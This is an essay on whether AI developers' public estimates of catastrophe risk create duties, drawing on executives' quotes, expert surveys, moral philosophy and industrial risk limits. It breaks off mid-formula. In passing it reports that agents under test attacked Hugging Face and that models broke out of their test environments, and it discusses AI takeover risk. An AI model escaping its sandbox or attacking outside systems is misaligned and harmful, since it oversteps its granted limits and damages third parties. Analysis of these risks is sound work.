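# What an AI Developer's Own Stated Catastrophe Probability Should Oblige It to Do

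## What developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. For several years, people who run or work at these companies have publicly put a percentage on the chance that AI will cause a disaster, often between 10 and 25 percent. Such a percentage is a stated catastrophe probability, known in the industry as "p(doom)". The companies have continued to build more powerful models, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

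To most outsiders, it looks inconsistent for developers to keep building AI that they say could cause a catastrophe. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there was a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, gave the usual insider explanation when he wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

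Whether that explanation excuses anything depends on what the developers owe other people. A duty is something a person or company must do whether or not it suits them, and more than one legal duty might apply. Negligence is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care, so a plaintiff has to show that the company should have acted differently. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, with no need to prove fault. Developers have also written rules for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. A statement about risk could bear on each of these in ways that depend on exactly what the speaker said.

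### The statements

The most quoted figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Asked for his p(doom) at the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He had earlier given a range of 10 to 25 percent, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither statement mentions extinction, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the earlier range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species".

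Sources give different estimates for Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models. Axios puts his estimate of the chance that AI could destroy the world at "as high as 20%"; Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts it between 10 and 20 percent; and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists 10 to 30 percent. None of the three gives an occasion or a time span for the figure. In remarks after releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk gave no number. He said he thought the outcome would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

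When a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman of OpenAI on 30 July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). His other remarks suggest greater concern. He has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he signed the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (Fortune, 2023). *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints an older remark that AI will "probably most likely" end the world, but that there will be great companies in the meantime. In September 2026 he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would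 disappoint his investors if he had to stop development.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also avoided giving a figure. He calls himself an optimist but concedes that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Yann LeCun, who founded the developer AMI Labs, rejects the worry almost entirely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01 percent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he considers any such number a wild guess and AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

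On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger did in a reply. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10 percent "within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote the same evening that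 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Some readers took these statements for advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. That charge is weak against Coxon. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks still worked for a company weeks away from a planned share sale, so a financial motive is harder to rule out for them. But The State of AI, an industry newsletter, sensibly points out that no underwriter wants a client's head of alignment to announce just before the investor roadshow that there is no plan.

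The highest short-term figures come from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because he thought OpenAI could lower that risk. In a lecture that November, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops ordinary life for his listeners, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins also quotes him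 putting the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can.

### What the percentages refer to

One man gave estimates of 10, 20 and roughly 50 percent in a single month without contradicting himself, because he was estimating different things. The same is true of the speakers as a group.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time span | Speaking as |
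|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Chief executive |
| Musk, undated | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world (press paraphrase) | None given | Owner |
| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Chief executive |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Employee |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | Board member |
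| Christiano, November 2026 | "Maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Board member |

The most important difference between these estimates is the event each one describes. Civilization can go catastrophically wrong and leave billions of people alive, so Amodei's 25 percent is compatible with a chance of extinction either well below Hubinger's or above it.

Time spans are just as easy to misread. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). Christiano's 10 percent for a single year is about ten times that rate, though the two figures look alike in a headline. Even careful writers misstate time spans. Shendruk's critical piece *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens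 his period by more than half.

Finally, every figure in the table concerns total risk, the chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole, whoever causes it. None estimates marginal risk, the difference that one developer's conduct makes to that total. Marginal risk can be negative if a careful company displaces a careless one, and Anthropic's defenders believe that this is the case. Hubinger came closest to addressing the risk from his own firm's products. The State of AI reports that he called the risk from current models low, citing Anthropic's own risk report, and said he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. Most headlines left that out. Quoting his 10 percent as the danger of Anthropic's present models therefore contradicts what he said, and he did not apply the figure to the company's future models either.

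### When an employee's words count as the company's

Not everyone who works for a company speaks for it. American courts use Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide which statements can be used against a company. A plaintiff can use a statement if the speaker had authority to speak on the subject, if the company adopted the statement as its own, or if an employee made it while still employed and about a matter within the scope of the job.

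Amodei's statement passes easily because a chief executive answering a question about his company's technology on a conference stage is speaking for the company in any ordinary sense. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* correctly stresses that Hubinger's number was personal rather than official, but the third route does not require permission to speak. He was an employee, and Anthropic pays him to study the danger of misaligned AI, so a court could well admit his post. Marks wrote expressly in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That disclaimer shows that he lacked authority to speak for Anthropic, but it probably does not take the subject outside his job. Coxon had already resigned, so his posts fall outside the rule, however well informed. Christiano is a director, and a single director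 does not ordinarily speak for a board. Patel (2026), introducing an interview titled *Paul Christiano*, presents him as a private citizen.

Admitting a statement in evidence does not show that the company believes it. Hubinger's post is good evidence that a responsible specialist held the view and some evidence that management had notice of it, but it does not establish 10 percent as Anthropic's estimate. That week, a company spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said that AI brings "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also pointed to the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, but gave no percentage. A plaintiff who wants the company's own words on the danger would do better to cite the risk warnings in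 its share-sale filing.

### How far anyone can trust the numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk similarly objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions, but readers can compare the developers' figures with those of larger groups who answered a fixed question.

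The most recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that began with more than 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and some 1,400 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates as 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

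Developers say they are building a future of rapid progress, so their estimates should be compared with the higher set of estimates. Hubinger's is still far above that set. He puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at more than 10 percent, while the median expert puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5 percent. He may know more, since people in his position see models before release, and the survey closed before the summer's reports of models breaking out of their test environments. He may also belong to a group whose members joined partly because they feared AI.

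*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the average estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, roughly three times the average among AI researchers on a similar question. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are plainly not a random sample, and neither are people who take jobs in alignment.

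Estimates are higher when "catastrophe" is defined more broadly. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts, in a study that MIT Sloan summarised under the heading that catastrophic AI risks lie far above standard tolerability thresholds. According to Scribner's chart of the results, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent under business as usual. The forecasting panel's figure was 1 percent by 2030, but the difference is at least partly due to definitions. The study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

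In the largest survey, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed their answers. The median was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The answers vary too widely for either average to represent a consensus. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10 percent. Kauk says the models are probably repeating published polls, so their agreement doesn't independently support anyone's estimate.

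AI experts and superforecasters also disagree. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which Digital Watch summarised in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 percent when respondents gave a percentage and about 750,000 times smaller when they gave odds of "1 in X".

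A developer's estimate of 10 or 25 percent is thus poor evidence of the true probability, but decent evidence of what the speaker believes. The problem remains even if the sceptical forecasters are right. The least worried group in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent, which, with a world population of about eight billion, gives an expected death toll of some 30 million people.

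## Whether believing or stating a probability creates a duty

When a developer publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, its belief, its evidence for that belief, and its statement could each create a duty. The three usually occur together, but an engineer can hold the belief and keep quiet, and a promoter can announce a number he doesn't believe.

Critics often combine arguments based on a developer's stated probability with arguments based on evidence of harm. The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quoted Hubinger and Marks and demanded that AI companies stop strengthening agents that work for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. Yet Newport thinks Hubinger's number is baseless. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It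 Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to create superintelligence. He still called OpenAI negligent, because agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that summer. That charge rests on the attack, so it would stand even if nobody at OpenAI had ever estimated the chance of extinction.

### The three drugs

Philosophers disagree about whether duty depends on the facts, on the evidence or on what a person believes. Much of the argument concerns a case from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill, a doctor, is choosing among three drugs for a patient with an unpleasant skin condition. Drug B will relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs A and C, one is a complete cure and the other is poison, and Jill's evidence gives her no way to tell which. If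 a cure is worth 100 points, partial relief 80 and a death −10,000, prescribing A or C has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950, compared with 80 for drug B.

A is in fact the cure, so a fact-relative duty, meaning what a person ought to do given how things really are, would require Jill to prescribe it. But a conscientious doctor would prescribe B, knowing that it is not the best of the three. Gambling on A would be reckless even if the patient recovered. A critic reviewing Michael Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* remarks that it would be odd for such a doctor to hand over a harmless drug while thinking that she was doing wrong.

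In this version Jill's beliefs match her evidence. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* alters the case so that they differ. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. Her fact-relative duty is to prescribe A. Her belief-relative duty, which takes her beliefs as true, is to prescribe B. Her evidence-relative duty, which depends on her evidence whatever she believes, is to prescribe C.

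Derek Parfit thought the objective, subjective and evidence-based senses of "ought" were all legitimate. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his warning that people who fail to distinguish them may "needlessly disagree". Zimmerman replies that Jill can prescribe only one drug. If a well-informed friend tells her that she ought objectively to give drug A, subjectively drug B and, on the evidence, drug C, she still doesn't know which to prescribe. He concludes that only one kind of "ought" guides a conscientious person, and that it depends on the evidence.

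Fact-relative duty is equally useless to a developer deciding whether to train a more powerful model, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model will be beneficial or disastrous. That leaves belief-relative and evidence-relative duty, which both need some care when the belief is a probability. Parfit defined an act as wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were the person's beliefs true. Kiesewetter (2012) points out in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* that this definition fails in Parfit's own example of 100 miners trapped in one of two shafts. Rescuers who flood one shaft have an even chance of saving everyone or killing everyone, while flooding both saves 90 for certain. They ought to flood both. But their beliefs are all true, so Parfit's definition makes flooding both wrong, because someone who knew all the facts would flood the empty shaft.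 A belief-relative duty therefore has to take account of the uncertainty in the belief. A developer who believes there is a 10 percent chance of disaster has the duties of someone facing that chance, which may be less demanding than the duties of someone who is sure of disaster.

### What a believer owes

One argument for holding developers to their stated probabilities is that their actions should be consistent with what they say they believe. If a man thinks a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing and drives a school bus over it anyway, he either doesn't believe the number or doesn't care enough about the children. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reasons this way about Amodei. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

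Consistency alone can't settle what a developer should do. A developer can believe that total risk is 25 percent and still build without contradicting itself if it thinks its own work lowers the total. But a company that builds because it is more careful than others has to be more careful, even when care costs it money, and has to keep checking that its presence really does lower the risk. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. By the same arithmetic, a developer whose conduct adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk causes over eight million deaths in expectation. If it entered the field to reduce the risk, it can hardly call that negligible.

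Belief also affects blame. Zimmerman holds that evidence determines what people ought to do, while their beliefs determine how much they are to blame for failing to do it. A company that never noticed a danger may have an excuse that is unavailable to one that estimated its probability. The law draws a related distinction by treating recklessness as worse than carelessness.

Zimmerman himself, however, argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that blame always traces back to something the person believed at the time to be wrong. Amodei believes that AI may go very badly, but not that building it is wrong, so on this theory his 25 percent estimate would not make him blameworthy. That seems too lenient. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, sincerely convinced that his hurry justifies it, has still knowingly risked other people's lives, and most people would blame him unless the hurry really did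 justify it. The special blame for disregarding a known risk should therefore depend on whether the developer's justification is good, and sincerely believing in it is not enough.

### The developer who denies the danger

If duty depended on belief, the people least worried about AI would have the weakest duties. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than Hubinger's, but few people would accept that his company is therefore allowed to be a thousand times less careful with the same system. A company could also reduce its duties by hiring optimists, or by never asking its staff how likely they think a catastrophe is.

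The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford addressed this problem in a story that The Marginalian (2017) reprints in part. A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unfit to carry emigrants, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea, where it sinks. Clifford grants that the owner came to believe sincerely in the ship, but says that he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, only "not found out". He also imagines an owner who is certain that his ship is sound but still feels obliged to have it examined before trusting lives to it. On that view, LeCun's company has to run the tests even if he is right about AI.

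Duties follow the evidence, so a developer can't escape them by denying the risk. Developers who have read the same incident reports and seen the same test results owe the same care, whatever their leaders believe. This view also explains the public's rights better than one that ties duties to belief. Zimmerman's reviewer describes a jury that convicts an innocent defendant out of unconscious bias, even though his lawyers have refuted the prosecution's case. The defendant had a right to be acquitted whatever the jurors believed. Likewise, people exposed to an AI system have the same right to care from an optimistic developer as from a pessimistic one.

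But it matters which evidence counts. Zimmerman admits that he has little to say about what makes evidence "available". In his later book he counts only the justified beliefs that a person has formed. Applying this standard to companies would bring the loophole back, since a developer that skipped a test for dangerous capabilities would form no belief about them and so have no duty to take precautions against them. Zimmerman's reviewer objects that conscientious people investigate to find out what duties they already have. A developer's relevant evidence should therefore include what reasonable testing would have revealed.

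Sceptics can accept a duty to investigate. In *Existential Risk*, a 2023 newsletter column, a writer unconvinced by extinction fears felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and to make sure he understood them. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety for much the same reason. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were high. A developer doesn't need to believe in a 10 percent risk, or in any particular number, to have a duty to investigate.

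### Holding speakers to their own numbers

A sincere statement can still add to the duties of the developer who makes it. Suppose the shared evidence supports a risk of 0.4 percent, but a developer sincerely says 10 percent. The developer can't defend a safeguard that would be adequate only at 0.4 percent, because it has already judged that the evidence supports a higher risk. Everyone owes the precautions that the evidence supports, including those who stated no probability, but this developer also owes at least the precautions that a 10 percent risk would require.

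A good objection to this minimum is that an anxious developer's mistaken number can't by itself make a precaution necessary. Kiesewetter argues that merely believed reasons carry no real force, and in Zimmerman's version of the Jill case, Jill ought to prescribe C even though she believes in B. It is therefore better to treat the minimum as a burden of justification, so that a developer may take fewer precautions than its number implies once it has explained what was wrong with the number. The minimum also makes most sense for precautions that burden the developer itself. If a company's exaggerated fears delayed a useful medicine, the harm would fall on patients.

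Amodei draws a similar line in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published four months after he gave his 25 percent figure. He calls voluntary safety measures by companies "a no-brainer", but wants government action to stay limited until there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, because laws bind people who doubt the risks and "there is some chance they are right". In effect, he treats his own belief as enough reason to burden his own company, but asks for shared evidence before burdening anyone else. That division is reasonable, but it leaves him less room to cite uncertainty when the question is what Anthropic should do voluntarily.

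The minimum applies only to the risk the speaker estimated. Hubinger's 10 percent is an estimate of total risk, so it sets no minimum for any single Anthropic model. But it commits him to the view that the danger is serious enough to measure each model's contribution.

### What speaking in public adds

A public warning puts people other than the speaker on notice. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. After such a letter, no frontier developer can plausibly say it was unaware of the danger, even if its chief executive has declined to give a probability.

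Other people may also rely on what developers say. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension, and put humanity's odds of surviving to 2030 at almost 90 percent. The article misreads the time span of Hubinger's estimate, as Shendruk did, and a reader who stopped saving for retirement because of it would be acting on a risk that Hubinger never stated. A forecast isn't a promise, but a forecaster who knows that people are misreading it should correct them, particularly when they treat it as expert advice.

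Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks developers should explain the dangers without publishing a probability. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10 percent, Gold argues, most people mistake a personal judgment for an expert estimate. The complaint about false precision is fair, especially if, as Axios reports, 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for "enormous uncertainty". But a warning of "serious risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two, so the public has less to question and less to hold the speaker to. It would be better to publish the number and state what event it refers to, what time span it covers and how much of it is guesswork.

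Speakers also owe their listeners reasons. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", according to Fortune (2026), because he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. His experience at two companies gave people grounds to take him seriously, but they still didn't know what to fix. Someone who warns that a company is gambling with people's lives should disclose as much of the basis for the warning as he properly can. Rules on disclosure have to address whether such demands make companies less willing to speak.

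The charge that the warnings are advertising raises the question of whether developers believe them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes of Anthropic's marketing department, "It is called 'existential risk.'" A developer that announced a danger it didn't believe in would have no belief to act consistently with, but it would have lied about a matter of life and death. Most promotion is less clear-cut, since an executive can sincerely believe in a risk and also mention it to help sales.

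In *Telling the Truth* (1991), a different Jackson, writing about medical ethics, distinguishes lies from other intentional deception. She thinks everyone has a duty not to lie, with some exceptions, but that other deception is wrong only when it breaches trust. Patients trust doctors because they usually can't check what doctors tell them, and the public is in a similar position when developers describe models that outsiders haven't seen. A developer that exaggerates a danger to impress investors, or plays it down to reassure them, abuses that trust even if every sentence is literally true.

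Insincerity therefore releases a speaker from few duties. A developer that says its warnings were only marketing loses the credit it received for candour and owes the public a retraction. It also still has every duty that the evidence creates.

### Amodei's argument against the dice

Treating a catastrophe probability like Jill's fifty-fifty gamble assumes that the odds are fixed before anyone acts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects that assumption, saying it is fundamentally wrong to see AI development, as people long have, as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and that "with the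 right choices" the risks can be very small.

He is right that the odds are not fixed, which weakens the common argument that the number alone justifies a halt. A 25 percent chance of disaster under current practices doesn't show that the technology carries the same risk however people build it, and the argument overlooks the possibility of building it more safely.

In other respects his argument makes the duty stronger. If the odds were fixed, a developer could only decide whether to proceed. A developer that can change the odds is also responsible for each safeguard it could have added and didn't, and it has told the public that the danger is partly under its control.

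The argument also has an awkward consequence for Amodei's own estimate of 25 percent. Let *q* be the chance that builders and governments act carefully, *c* the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *d* the risk if they don't. The total risk is then *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. Suppose careful conduct brings the risk down to 1 percent. Even if careless conduct always ended in disaster, a total of 25 percent would require at least a 24 percent chance that people won't be careful. If careless conduct leads to disaster half the time, that chance rises to about 49 percent. Amodei gave his estimate 14 months before this essay and may have changed his mind since. Much of the carelessness he feared may also be other people's. But anyone who believes both that careful conduct would make the risk small and that the total risk is 25 percent is predicting a substantial chance that people won't make the right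 choices, and should say whose choices they mean.

A stated probability of catastrophe may depend partly on the speaker's own future choices. Suppose a company plans to train a dangerous model and keep it locked away if the tests go badly, but suspects that under commercial pressure it would release the model anyway. Actualist philosophers judge an act by what the person would really do next, so they would tell the company not to train the model. Possibilists, Zimmerman among them, judge an act by the best course open to the person, so they might tell the company to train the model and then keep it locked away. Both deny that predicting the release makes it permissible. The actualist advice is safer for the public because it doesn't assume restraint that the company doubts it has.

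Anthropic has begun to act on Amodei's argument. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company may have reasons to do less alone than under a rule that also binds its rivals. But if Amodei thinks safety requires the longer wait, he owes the public an explanation of why 14 days is enough for Anthropic.

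Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". This makes the duty to stop depend on the company's own belief, so Anthropic, like the deniers, can avoid that duty as long as it stays hopeful. The condition is also easy to meet, because building AI safely can be possible even though, as Hubinger wrote, Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Clifford's shipowner could truthfully have said that it is possible to build a seaworthy ship, but he still had a duty to find out whether his own ship was seaworthy.

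## How large a risk one may impose on people who have not agreed to it

Unlike the emigrants on Clifford's ship, who chose to sail, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not chosen to take the risk, and refusing to use the technology wouldn't protect them. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against being put at risk would be entirely implausible, because modern societies depend on technologies that endanger other people. Anyone who drives to work, for example, imposes a small chance of death on strangers. Some risks are therefore permissible without consent, but a developer that believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has to explain why a risk that large could be one of them.

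### Limits in other industries

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An activity may impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year on a member of the public, and at most 1 in 1,000 on a worker. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the upper limit, it treats an activity as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

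Hubinger's estimate works out to about 1 percent a year, and since he was describing the death of all humans, each person's risk is the same. That is 100 times HSE's limit for the public. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so this would roughly double it.

A developer could fairly object that the 10 percent is total risk, while HSE's limit applies to a single activity. But to meet that limit, a company would have to be responsible for less than a hundredth of the total. No leading developer could easily claim so small a share unless it argued that its work makes no difference to the total or lowers it.

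The limits began with nuclear power. HSE published the first version in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. It revised the document in 1992 and extended the approach to other industries in 2001. HSE calls the numbers guidelines and says they "rarely bite", since most industries do far better. In the late 1990s, for example, domestic and other gas use killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain. Some safety engineers dislike such targets altogether, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. But a risk 100 times over the limit is too large to dismiss on the grounds that the limit is only a rough guideline.

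HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This criterion comes from the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames, after improvements there. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be one chance in 800 billion a year. That number is too small to mean much, and HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites. Still, any sensible extension of it would permit a larger disaster less often, and 1 percent a year is 50 times HSE's limit for 50 deaths.

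The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach in its 1986 safety goals, which compare the risks from reactors with the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal limits the added risk to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. A risk of 1 percent a year is 20,000 times that limit.

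### Compton's three in a million

The closest precedent for a risk to everyone is the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer raised it during the Manhattan Project with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would not have proceeded if the chance of destroying the earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. If Compton's limit is taken at face value, a 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times higher. Compton also thought he was racing a far worse rival, yet he told Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk.

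The figure is less reliable than its fame suggests, because it is second-hand and Buck published it more than a decade after the war. Later writers have also misquoted it. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as "one in three million", which would be nine times stricter. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. Ignition, he wrote, "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". A report by three project scientists explains that air loses energy as radiation faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it.

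*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) notes that the last sentence of that report calls further work "highly desirable", and says the project went ahead regardless. But the report appeared in 1946, the year after the test, so that sentence can't have been a warning that anyone ignored.

The better lesson is that the physicists answered the public's concern with a calculation from known physics. Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination, even though he thought the danger imaginary. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do something similar by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. His own figure is 90 percent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Nobody has a theory of AI from which to derive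 this probability, so for now a Compton constant would be one more estimate.

### What faster growth is worth

Limits on industrial risk assume benefits such as electricity or cheaper chemicals. The best defence of allowing AI a much higher risk is that its benefits could be much larger. Expected-value reasoning weighs those benefits against the danger. The Hand formula in negligence law makes a similar comparison, between the burden of a precaution and the probability of harm times the loss. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. About 62 million people already die each year, so that is about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. If AI could end most disease, taking a large risk might save lives in expectation.

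The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström, who reports this, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At a 2 percent risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to calculate the parameter. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who maximises everyone's expected well-being and must decide whether to adopt an AI that speeds up growth but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If *U₀* is total future well-being without the AI and *U₁* is the total with it, provided that nothing goes wrong, the planner should adopt it when the risk is below

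δ* = 1 − *U₀*/*U₁*.

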